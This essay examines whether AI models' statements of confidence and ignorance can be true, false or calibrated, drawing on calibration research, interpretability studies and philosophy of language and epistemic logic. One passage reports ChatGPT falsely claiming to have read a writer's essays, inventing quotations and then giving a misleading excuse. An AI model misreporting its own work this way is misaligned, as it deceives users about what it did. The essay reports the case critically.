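# Can an AI system's statements about its own ignorance be true, false or calibrated?

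## Three ways an AI can state its own ignorance

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make statements about the limits of their own knowledge as well as about the world. Some philosophers argue that these statements are neither true nor false, or that many of them are too vague to tell a reader anything. In many experiments, researchers treat the statements as measurements and score them, much as one would score a weather forecaster's predictions. The philosophers and the researchers often have different statements in mind.

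Suppose a user is writing a page of local history and asks a model when the town's old bridge opened. The model answers, "1931, though I am only about 70% sure." The user asks who designed the bridge, and the model writes, "I don't know." The user then pastes in the finished page and asks whether it is ready to print. The model corrects one date and adds, "There may be something here that I am missing."

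The remark about 1931 is a graded report, which gives, in a number or in words, how sure the system is of a particular answer. "I don't know" is an abstention, in which the system declines to answer a particular question. The closing remark is a general admission of ignorance. It acknowledges that the system does not know something or has got something wrong, without specifying what.

### What each statement would have to match

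If a model gives "70%" as its confidence that the bridge opened in 1931, the true date alone cannot show that the figure was wrong. One way to judge the figure is to check whether about seven in ten of the answers the model marks "70%" are right. Another is to compare it with how confident the model itself is about 1931. In a person, such a figure would report what philosophers call a credence. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1, or, in the short definition that Goodman (2024) quotes, a numerical degree of confidence. Whether language models have credences is an open question. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, call it at least plausible that they do but consider the current evidence inconclusive.

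Researchers can measure a related quantity, the model's intrinsic uncertainty, without settling that question. Intrinsic uncertainty is how unsettled the model's own answer is. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes putting the same question to the model many times and counting how many of the new answers contradict the original one. More contradictions mean higher intrinsic uncertainty. A change of wording does not count, so "1961" and "August 4, 1961" do not contradict each other as birth dates.

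When a graded report is in words, the reader also has to know what probability a word like "likely" stands for. Nobody specifies this in ordinary conversation, but *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models ten phrases to choose from and tied each to a band of probability. "Likely" meant 0.6 to 0.7, and "Almost certain" meant 0.9 to 1.0.

An abstention is right, on the natural reading, if the model really lacks the answer, so that a forced reply would have been wrong or right only by luck. This differs from the model's confidence in a given answer, and Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured the two separately in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. To measure confidence in an answer, they showed a model a question with a proposed answer (the first president of the United States, George Washington) and recorded the probability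 it gave to the option "True". For the other quantity, they trained models to predict, without seeing a proposed answer, the probability that they knew the answer to a question.

Even a perfect estimate of that probability would not determine when a model should abstain. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of a set of questions, and is right 60% of the time. If it abstains on all of them, it avoids four wrong answers in ten but withholds six right ones, as Yona and colleagues point out. If it hedges instead, the reader gets all the answers along with a warning. Abstaining therefore involves both an estimate and a decision about how much error to tolerate, and a reader can accept the estimate but disagree with the decision. A model may also fail to answer for reasons other than ignorance, such as an ambiguous question. The user can resolve the ambiguity by clarifying the question,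 but clarifying won't help if the model doesn't recall the answer.

An AI's general admission that it has missed something on a page is true if the page contains at least one error or gap that it overlooked. Errors it noticed do not count, because it could have corrected them. An overlooked error or gap is usually called an unknown unknown, something a system does not know that it does not know. A long enough page nearly always contains one, so some philosophers complain that the admission is too safe to be worth making.

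The claim of unseen understanding is close to the general admission. It is the claim that some understanding exists which nobody can at present display. A model that has worked through a difficult proof may write, "There is something here I do not grasp," which places the missing understanding outside the model, in a better mathematician or perhaps in no one yet. It may also write, "I understand more than I can show," which places the understanding inside the model. People make this second claim about themselves. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, opens its chapter on language models with a line from an Agatha Christie novel to the effect that we know much more "than we know we know".

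Similarly, some researchers suppose that a model's internals encode which statements are true, and that present methods are too crude to extract this information. Yona and colleagues are sceptical that any such encoding covers the whole range of obscure facts. Either claim would be true if the hidden understanding existed. But nobody can produce that understanding as evidence without making it visible, and until someone does, a listener has trouble telling the claim from an empty one.

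### Where the written "70%" comes from

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks one of these words at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next token, and "Darwin" is likely to follow it.

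Sampling is why the same question can get different answers each time. How much they vary depends partly on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. In the four-word example, halving the temperature from its normal value of 1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.95. Anyone who measures intrinsic uncertainty by repeated asking has to keep the temperature fixed, or the more consistent answers at a lower temperature will be mistaken for greater certainty.

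A model generates its confidence figure as text too. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, explains that after the word "Confidence", the model gives a probability to each of the tokens from 0 to 100, as it would to any other candidates for the next token. So when a model writes "1931, about 70% sure", there are at least three numbers: the probability it gave to "1931" when it wrote the date, the 70 it wrote, and the probability it gave to writing "70", which might have been 0.4, with "80" almost as likely. No rule in the sampling procedure copies the first number into the second.

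The probability a model assigns to an answer can depend heavily on the text before it, which makes it hard to compare with the model's stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured each answer's probability after different text, keeping the answer and its stated confidence fixed. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a best guess and a confidence figure. Anyone checking a stated 70% against the model's probability for the answer must therefore first decide which preceding text to use.

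To some critics, a model's statements of confidence look like imitation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write figures such as "61%", and how later work on phrases like "I'm sure" suggested that models reproduce the way their training text uses such language. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that when a model answers a question about its confidence, "the answer is more text", and that the model has learned how people express confidence, with no guarantee about how often they are right when they do.

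The figure is generated text, but so is "1931", and that date is still either right or wrong. The important question is what leads the system to generate "70" rather than "40".

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence on whether a model assesses its answer while producing it or only when the prompt asks for a confidence rating. The researchers examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, while it rated its own answers to trivia questions. Their evidence suggests that the model makes the assessment while answering. The assessment appears at the line break just after the answer, and the model uses it later when it writes the rating.

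In the most informative test, the team took the internal activity at that line break from a question on which the model had reported low confidence and inserted it into the processing of a question on which it had reported high confidence. The reported confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not produce this fall. The stored assessment also explained differences in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not, so the stated confidence reflected more than the fluency of the answer.

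The experiments covered three open models, and the instructions in the main ones ruled out written reasoning before the rating. When the team scrambled the answer and then restored the activity at the line break, only part of the original confidence returned, so the models may also arrive at the rating by other routes. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that these models' ratings are stock phrases unconnected to their answers. It does not show whether the assessments behind the ratings are any good.

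### Truth and scores

A sentence is truth-apt if it can be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* contrasts "You are going to shut the door", which describes a state of affairs and is truth-apt, with the command "Shut the door!", which is not. Grammar is an unreliable guide to truth-aptness, since philosophers have argued for a century that moral sentences look like descriptions but serve another purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* gives the example of a person who can either say that she dislikes something, which is true or false, or boo, which is neither.

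People can also either state that they are unsure or express doubt with a shrug. The sceptic suspects that a model's "I am 70% sure" is worded as a statement but functions only as a shrug does. Keeling and Street argue that when scientists write that a model is 70% confident, they mean it literally and make a claim about the model that can be true or false. That could hold even if the model's own first-person sentence only expressed doubt or imitated an expression of it.

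The experiments use three measures that are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Faithfulness is how closely the uncertainty a model states matches its intrinsic uncertainty.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose it attaches "60% sure" to every answer and gets 60% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling which answers to trust. Yona and colleagues use this example to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Or suppose the model gives the same wrong date for the bridge every time and writes that it is certain. This is a confident error, but it is also perfectly faithful, because the model does give that answer consistently. Yona and colleagues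 count such cases as honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can fix.

Models are poor at faithfulness, even though it seems easier to achieve because a model's words only have to match its own uncertainty, not the facts. Yona and colleagues put current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what a model would get if its hedging were unrelated to its intrinsic uncertainty.

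### The dispute

Some philosophers deny that a model's profession of doubt can be true or false, because it expresses or imitates doubt and describes nothing. Others object only to general admissions of ignorance, arguing that even a true one identifies no particular fact and so tells the hearer nothing definite. Both views conflict with a research programme that collects such reports and scores them against results. Experiments can't settle the part of this dispute that concerns logic and language, but the rest depends on five factual questions. Does the report reflect a state inside the model? Does it concern what this model knows, or only which questions are hard for anybody? Do models abstain when they lack the answer? Can anyone estimate how much a model has missed without knowing where the gaps are? When developers train a model to be candid about its limits, do its reports match its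 state more closely, or does it only sound more modest?

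## The view that an AI's report of doubt is neither true nor false

Two arguments lead to this view. The first is that a model's "I don't know" has no speaker behind it, and that words without a speaker mean nothing and so cannot be true or false. If this is sound, it applies equally to a model's statement that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The second argument is about the language of uncertainty, whether a model or a person uses it. Some philosophers think that a person who says "It will probably rain" is expressing a degree of belief, much as a frown expresses displeasure, rather than describing anything. On their view, the sentence would be neither true nor false even if a meteorologist said it.

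### The argument that there is no speaker

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. They conclude that the outputs of language models are meaningless. A meaningless string makes no claim, so on this view nothing a model writes about its own ignorance is true or false.

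Their case for the first premise begins with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they assume she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, because her sentence would have been true on her hearers' reading. The speaker's intention also settles which comparison counts for words such as "tall", since a boy of 130 cm is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being.

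Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words, because marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and the same marks could belong to many possible languages. In "There is something in the boot", for example, "boot" can mean footwear, in Canadian English, or the luggage space of a car, in British English, and an intention is needed to settle which conventions apply. The intention need not be conscious. They count it as implicit if a concept in the speaker's mind, such as the concept of the flying mammal, explains why she produced the word.

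The argument for the second premise draws on how models work. The tokens a model processes often do not match words. Each token enters the model as a number, and the number for "bat" is the same whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. Training adjusts the model to predict tokens. Engineers can train the same type of network on protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its calculations marks the data as language. The random draw that picks each token can also produce contradictory answers to the same question, whereas a person who hesitates between phrasings is usually choosing among ways of saying the same thing.

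Readers still find the outputs meaningful, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to a kind of pretence. If an ant happened to trace Sita's sentence in the sand, a passer-by would read it as English but would admit, if pressed, that it meant nothing. They call the meaning that readers give such strings "ersatz meaning" and think it is often worth attributing, because readers acquire true beliefs that way. On this view, a user who reads "I don't know" and looks elsewhere for the name of the bridge's designer is responding sensibly, even though the string means nothing.

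In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but have a meaning within a game of make-believe, as a doll represents a baby when children play. Users go along with the pretence that a character is speaking, and need not be deluded about the software. In Mallory's simplest example, a pocket calculator, nobody intended the particular marks on the display, yet people treat them as numerals and learn the answer to a sum. On this account, the report "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" is strictly false, since Siri says nothing, but through the pretence it conveys a fact about the real cinema.

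An admission of ignorance is harder to apply outside the game than a film's starting time. The starting time is a fact about the cinema that the user learns through the character's remark, whereas "I don't know" is about the character. A user who concludes from it that the software has no answer is drawing an inference about the machine, and needs some reason to think that the character's ignorance corresponds to the machine's. Mallory allows that people often play such games to learn about the machine's workings, but whether they succeed depends on the particular system.

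### Being wrong without asserting anything

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, make a narrower denial. They hold that a model can assert a claim, that is, put it forward as true, only if it meets two requirements. It must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been through pre-training, in which it learns to continue text, fails the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness, or for groundedness (keeping to what their sources support), may meet the first but still fail the second.

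Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain where chatbots fail to meet Butlin and Viebahn's conditions for being sanctioned. People can sanction a speaker only if they track its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. People can track a chatbot's credibility, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape them in training. But losing credibility is bad only for something with interests. Having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to attribute either to current chatbots. They illustrate the need for interests with a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer responds to its users' judgement of its credibility, but it is hard to believe that they are sanctioning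 it or that it asserts a temperature.

Even if a model cannot assert anything, it does not follow that its "I don't know" is neither true nor false. A sentence can have content that fits or fails to fit the facts whether or not anyone asserts it. A printed timetable can be wrong about a train and a thermometer can read two degrees too high, although neither asserts anything.

A defender of the first argument can answer that people gave the timetable its meaning, since a railway employee wrote either the timetable or the program that produces it. Nobody at the company behind a chatbot chose the words "I don't know" for a question about a bridge. So the timetable shows that something can display content without asserting it, but it doesn't explain where a chatbot's content could come from.

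Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept that difference and propose another source of meaning. They present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, outputs are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots seem to lack the intentions, because developers tune them to produce text that raters prefer, and such text need not convey any particular claim. They reject the second claim and argue that it is false even of people.

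Stone and Stojnić's evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Her statement is false, and would be marked wrong in a trivia contest, even though she never intended to use the word "rats". On Stone and Stojnić's account, her word counts as "rats" because of the mechanism that selected it from her mental vocabulary and the chain of earlier uses through which it reached her. A language model has counterparts to both. It acquired its words from text that people wrote, and training leads it to represent "racket" differently when the nearby words are about tennis than when they are about noise. Stone and Stojnić draw a comparison with a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although the program does not intend to follow the rules.

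The point about "racket" also undermines part of the case for meaninglessness. Although "bat" enters a model as the same number in either sense, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye correctly say, the model then computes a new representation of each token in light of the tokens around it, and there is good evidence that these representations separate fine-grained senses of a word. So the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as an internal representation that explains the choice of word, which is close to a selecting mechanism. The stored assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B suggests that something of this kind underlies the model's confidence ratings.

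Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still object that a model can sort words by which other words they appear with, without grasping what they refer to. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English and whose text has the same statistics, but whose words have very different meanings. A model trained on that text would plausibly end up with the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside the network) and the same outputs as a model trained on English, so its outputs are not sensitive to meaning. But someone who traces a word's meaning to its history can accept all of this and still hold that the two models' identical strings differ in meaning, because they descend from communities that used the words differently.

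Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker who inherits a word's meaning must at least intend to use the word as others did. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a person who hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would be a nice name for an aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Stone and Stojnić explain the case without appealing to that intention. On their account, the person has coined a second word with the same spelling, and the old word keeps its meaning. This explanation is simpler, since it also covers the slip about rats.

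Critics of chatbots also need the outputs to have meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which to show a literary agent. When she doubted that it was reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines she had not written. When she challenged it again, it said that it could usually read pieces on one website but not on another, and that it had left out certain details "because I never saw them". This apparent admission of ignorance implied that ChatGPT had read the other pieces, which Stone and Stojnić report was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say only that the strings led a reader engaged in pretence to false beliefs, which seems strained because Guinzburg asked in earnest.

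Williams and Bayne take a middle position on whether chatbots can make assertions. They compare chatbots with a toddler who says "Zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may only half understand her words and have a weak grasp of what other people believe, but she is doing something like asserting, which they call proto-assertion. They argue that most objections to chatbot assertion show only that chatbots partly have the capacities it requires. A blind person can partly grasp "red" through its connections with other words, and a model might too. Marks and Tegmark found that directions of internal activity in two Llama models tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting this activity, they made the models treat false statements as true.

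Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, reject halfway cases because they think that asserting, like promising or betting, does not come in degrees. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), Almotahari argues on moral grounds that current models do not assert anything. On this view, a cooperative speaker takes proper account of what the hearer wants from the conversation, which Almotahari calls discursive respect, and anyone who shows this respect deserves it in return. People do not owe it to models, so models must lack it. Models therefore cannot pass on knowledge as a person does by giving her word, and may be more like reliable clocks.

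The outcome of this dispute has little bearing on whether "I don't know" is true. A three-year-old who says "Don't know" when asked who drew on the wall may have said something false, even if she doesn't yet fully understand assertion. A clock can also be wrong without asserting anything. If a model's words have their ordinary meaning, its "I don't know" is false whenever the thing that "I" refers to does know.

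### What "I" refers to

In ordinary speech, "I" refers to whoever is speaking. When a chatbot produces the word, it could refer to at least three things. The first is the weights, which stay the same between conversations. The second is the running system, which also includes the text of the conversation and any tools the developer has connected, such as a search engine. The third is the character that the output portrays. Mallory argues that the character is distinct from the software, since Siri remained the same character while its makers changed the software.

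Suppose a museum chatbot plays the toll-keeper of an old bridge in 1931. A visitor asks who designed the bridge, and the chatbot answers, "I don't know." Without tools, the model gives a different designer each time, so the weights don't supply the name. But the chatbot is connected to the museum's catalogue, and a search has just returned the designer's name. In the museum's story, nobody ever told the toll-keeper. The answer is true of the weights, false of the running system, and true of the toll-keeper within the story. If the curator rewrites the story so that the designer had told him the name, the answer becomes false of him, though the weights and the catalogue have not changed.

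Reports that give a degree of confidence raise the same difficulty. The weights alone might justify 40% confidence that the bridge opened in 1931, while the system with a newspaper report from the opening day might justify 95%.

Some philosophers propose that the speaker is a person or company behind the machine. Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, where the daughter speaks but the request is her father's. Williams and Bayne object that a typical chatbot has no one in the father's position, because no person decided what it would say. The proposal is even less attractive for statements of ignorance, because if the developer were the speaker, "I don't know" would mean that the company did not know who designed the bridge.

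The best reading of "I" in a model's statement probably depends on the occasion. A visitor who wants the designer's name needs to know whether the running system can supply it. An experimenter who disconnects the tools is asking about the weights, and someone enjoying the toll-keeper's stories is asking about the character. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language, rather than speakers' intentions, settle what a pronoun such as "she" refers to, and that these rules select the most prominent candidate that fits. But the rule for "I" developed among speakers who each offered only one candidate. Some of a model's sentences are therefore ambiguous, which is a less serious fault than being meaningless. Anyone testing them can specify the reading, and the readings often agree.

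### Doubt expressed and doubt described

The second argument for the view accepts that there is a speaker whose words have meaning. Its premise is that saying "probably" expresses a credence above one half and doesn't describe anything. If so, "It probably opened in 1931" is neither true nor false, like a boo, whether a historian or a model produces it.

The obvious alternative is that such sentences describe what somebody knows. "It might be raining" would mean that, for all the speaker knows, it is raining. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, raises a difficulty for this by comparing two sentences that nobody could sensibly say:

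- It is raining and I do not know that it is raining.
- It is raining and it might not be raining.

"It is raining and I do not know it" could easily be true. It sounds wrong only because a person who states that it is raining presents herself as knowing it, so the request "Suppose it is raining and I do not know it" is fine. But "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" is barely intelligible, though it should be just as easy to suppose if "might" described the speaker's knowledge. Any conditional that begins "If it is raining and it might not be raining" fails too.

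Yalcin turns this into a dilemma about "It is not raining and it might be raining." If both halves can be true together, a competent speaker should be able to suppose that they are. If they cannot, then "it might be raining" rules out "it is not raining" and so, by classical logic, entails "it is raining". That is absurd, since it might rain on a day when it does not.

Yalcin solves this by evaluating "might" against a body of information as well as a state of the world. When we suppose that it is raining, we temporarily adopt information that rules out its not raining, so we can't coherently also suppose that it might not be raining. Yalcin extends this account to "probably", since "Suppose it is raining and it probably isn't" is also incoherent.

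The evidence about supposing shows that "probably" does not work like a report on the speaker's mind, but not that sentences containing it lack truth values. To show that, expressivists need an account of what the sentences do instead. Eric Swanson, in *The Application of Constraint Semantics to the Language of Subjective Uncertainty* (2016), takes their meanings to be constraints on credences. "It probably opened in 1931" expresses the constraint that one's credence in 1931 be above one half, and a speaker who asserts it advises her hearers to meet that constraint. Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), takes the content to be a set of probability assignments, in this case all those that give 1931 a probability above one half. A person believes that content if her credences belong to the set, and Moss argues that such a belief can be knowledge.

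These constructions also answer an old objection to expressivism, the embedding problem. The following inference looks valid: if the bridge probably opened in 1931, the plaque is probably wrong; the bridge probably opened in 1931; so the plaque is probably wrong. But a person who states only the conditional has not expressed a high credence in 1931, and may think that date unlikely. If "probably" meant only the credence a speaker expresses with it, its meaning would change between the premises and the inference would depend on an equivocation. On Swanson's and Moss's accounts, "the bridge probably opened in 1931" contributes the same constraint or set in both premises, but a speaker expresses a credence that fits it only when she asserts the clause on its own.

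### "Probably" and "I am 70% sure"

A model that writes "I am about 70% sure that it opened in 1931" is using the form of a self-description. The supposing test separates such reports from statements with "probably". "Suppose the bridge opened in 1931 and it probably did not" is incoherent, but "Suppose the bridge opened in 1931 and I am only 30% sure that it did" describes being right without much confidence. In this respect, the first-person report is like "I do not know", Yalcin's own example of a sentence that is easy to suppose.

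The expressivist argument therefore applies to graded reports that use "probably", but not to those in the form "I am 70% sure" or to abstentions in the words "I don't know". Whether it applies to a general admission of ignorance depends on the wording. "I have missed something" passes the test as a description, so the argument does not apply to it. "There may be something here that I am missing" fails because of the word "may", since nobody can suppose both that she has missed nothing and that there may be something she has missed. The argument that there is no speaker, if it succeeds, applies to abstentions, graded reports and general admissions alike, whatever their wording.

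An expressivist can reply that a statement may look like a self-description without being one. Wittgenstein suggested in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that a child learns to say she is in pain in place of crying, and that the words, like the crying, express the pain rather than describe it. Philosophers call such first-person statements avowals. "I'm fairly sure it was 1931" might likewise express hesitation without describing it. People often use "I'm fairly sure" to soften an answer, and a listener who replies "No, it was 1928" is disputing the date, not the speaker's confidence.

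But a sentence can both express a state and describe it. Dorit Bar-On, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), distinguishes the act of avowing a state from the sentence that results. The act expresses the state directly, as a wince does, which helps explain why people seldom ask the speaker for evidence. The sentence still means that the speaker is in that state, and it is false if she is not. A doctor who says "She is not in pain" contradicts a patient who says "I am in pain", but could not contradict a cry in the same way.

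If a model has no confidence to express, its statement "I am 70% sure" is false, just as "I am in pain" is false when said by someone who is pretending. This is awkward for the sceptic, because the statement is not an avowal but still has a truth value. Keeling and Street leave open whether models have credences. The answer affects whether such statements are ever true, but they are true or false either way.

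### How much truth requires

Some philosophers would resist expressivism about "probably" on the grounds that a sentence needs little to be truth-apt. Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), defends a minimalism on which sentences are truth-apt if there are accepted standards for using them and they have the grammar of statements, which means that speakers can negate them, put them after "if" and report that someone believes them. "It probably opened in 1931" meets these conditions. A listener who replies "That's true" is only agreeing that it probably did.

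In *Minimalism and Truth Aptness* (1994), Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith object that a modest theory of truth does not justify a modest theory of truth-aptness. They argue that, as ordinarily understood, a truth-apt sentence is one that a speaker can use to give the content of a belief. A state of mind counts as a belief only if it responds to how things are and guides action in a distinctive way, and a sentence's grammar cannot guarantee that the state behind it does so.

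Their objection makes the status of "probably" depend on whether a credence of 0.7 is a kind of belief. Such a credence responds to evidence and guides action, so it is far more like a belief than like an expression of disapproval. It need not be a belief about a probability in the world, since the date of the bridge's opening was settled long ago. Moss's account treats it as a belief with an unusual content. The embedding problem also counts against denying that "probably" sentences can be true. Once expressivists have given these sentences contents that can be negated, believed and used in inferences, refusing to call those contents true begins to look like a choice about how to use the word "true".

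The objection is less useful to a sceptic about machines. Jackson, Oppy and Smith ask what speakers can use a sentence to do, and people use "I don't know" every day to give the content of a belief. A sceptic who denies that the same sentence can be true or false when a model produces it has to go back to the argument that there is no speaker.

Even if the expressivist is right that "It probably opened in 1931" has no truth value, the credence it expresses can still be more or less accurate. We can measure how far the credence is from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. If the bridge opened in 1931, a credence of 0.7 is off by 0.3 and a credence of 0.4 is off by 0.6. If it opened in 1928, they are off by 0.7 and 0.4. James Joyce built a theory of rational credence on this sort of accuracy in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). The comparison requires the claim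 that the bridge opened in 1931 to be true or false, but not the sentence that expresses the credence.

Even someone who accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion can compare a model's stated confidence with outcomes. An experimenter only has to stipulate that "70" on the screen counts as 0.7, and can then measure how far that is from the outcome and use a scoring rule to turn the distance into a score. The comparison does require a definite claim. "It probably opened in 1931" contains one, but "There may be something here that I am missing" contains only the claim that the model has overlooked something unspecified.

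## The view that a general admission of ignorance says nothing definite

A critic can accept that a model's words have meaning, and that "I have missed something on this page" is a description, but still object that the sentence says nothing definite. It identifies no line, date or fact, so a reader who believes it has nothing specific to act on. The critic may mean that nothing could count against the sentence, that it is true of everyone, or that it is too incomplete to be true or false. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

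### Untestable, trivial or incomplete

Suppose a model says of the page of local history, "There is something here that I do not see." The user rereads the page ten times and finds nothing. The statement could still be true, because the user may have missed the same thing. A failed search therefore cannot refute the statement, although finding the missing item would confirm it. Karl Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that this holds for any bare claim that something exists somewhere, and he excluded such claims from empirical science.

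The claim "I understand more than I can show" is even harder to refute. If the model then produces nothing further, that is what we would expect if the claim were true, and any step it does produce no longer counts as unshown.

The charge of triviality is that everyone who checks a long page misses something, so a hearer who already knows this learns nothing from being told. Claims to understand more than one can show may be just as common. Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell, since they can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. But someone who says "I understand more than I can show" after failing an examination claims more than Polanyi did, because he wants credit for the understanding. A person who admits ignorance is usually asking to be trusted less, so the hearer has more reason to demand evidence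 from the person who claims understanding.

The strongest charge is that such an admission is incomplete, because a trivial sentence is at least true. Kent Bach, in *Conversational Impliciture* (1994), discusses sentences like "Steel isn't strong enough", which are grammatical but state nothing until something is filled in, in this case what the steel isn't strong enough for. "There is something here that I do not see" may have the same gap, since "something" could range over misprints, events in the town's history or every fact there is. "I understand more than I can show" has two gaps, because a hearer needs to know what the extra understanding is about and what would count as showing it.

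### Why the speaker cannot name the missing truth

The obvious remedy is to ask the speaker to be more specific. The logician Frederic Fitch published an argument in 1963 which implies that the speaker cannot fully comply. Let K stand for "the speaker knows that", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". Suppose line 12 of the page gives a wrong date and the model has not noticed. If p is "line 12 is wrong", then p ∧ ¬Kp is true of the model. The model cannot know this about itself:

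1. Suppose that it does, so that K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
2. Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both halves (distribution), so Kp and K¬Kp.
3. Whatever anyone knows is true (factivity), so K¬Kp gives ¬Kp.
4. Kp and ¬Kp contradict each other.

A proofreader can know that line 12 is wrong and that the model does not know it. The model can learn later that it had missed the error, but it cannot know this while it is still missing the error. Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023), in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, describe the result as the start of a loop. If the model does not know that line 12 is wrong, it also does not know that it is ignorant of this truth. Its ignorance is then a second truth it does not know, and so on.

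Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, distinguishes knowing that something fits a description from knowing which thing fits it. Asking for specifics conflates the two. A person can know that someone is in the Library of Congress without knowing who is there. In symbols, K∃xFx (the speaker knows that something is F) does not imply ∃xKFx (there is something that the speaker knows to be F). Likewise, "I know that there is some fact I do not know" is unproblematic, but nobody can complete "The fact that I do not know is that ..." and know that the result is true.

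Rescher avoids this by naming a question instead of a truth. "Who designed the old bridge?" identifies exactly what a person doesn't know without giving the answer. Van Woudenberg, in *Ignorance*, a review of Rescher's book, adds that a statement can also do this if it names a definite proposition but leaves open whether it is true, as in "I do not know whether Jack has a Buick."

In one of his own examples, Rescher asks a computer, "When next you answer a question, will the answer be negative?" If the computer can answer only yes or no, "yes" is wrong because it is not a negative answer, and "no" is wrong because it is one. The computer could identify in advance the exact question it will get wrong.

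A list of the questions a model failed to answer can be valuable. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well, of which there are thousands by the company's account. That list would specify the model's ignorance in Rescher's way. OpenAI could not have listed the undetected errors in the manuscripts, because it would have had to detect them first.

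Rescher counts ignorance as an omission and error as getting the facts wrong, and this distinction limits his solution. A model that overlooks the wrong date in line 12 answers yes to the question "Is line 12 right?" rather than treating it as unanswerable. If it recognized that this answer was wrong, it would no longer give it. A speaker can therefore name the exact question it is declining to answer, but it cannot point to a specific mistake that it still believes. Any warning it gives about such mistakes has to be less specific.

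### Ignorance of one's own ignorance

Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, asks what people can know about gaps that they have not noticed. He uses three definitions:

- Someone is ignorant whether p if they know neither p nor its negation. In symbols, Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p.
- Someone is Rumsfeld ignorant of p if they are ignorant whether p and do not know that they are. In symbols, Ip ∧ ¬KIp.
- Someone is second-order ignorant whether p if they are ignorant whether they are ignorant whether p. In symbols, IIp = ¬KIp ∧ ¬K¬Ip.

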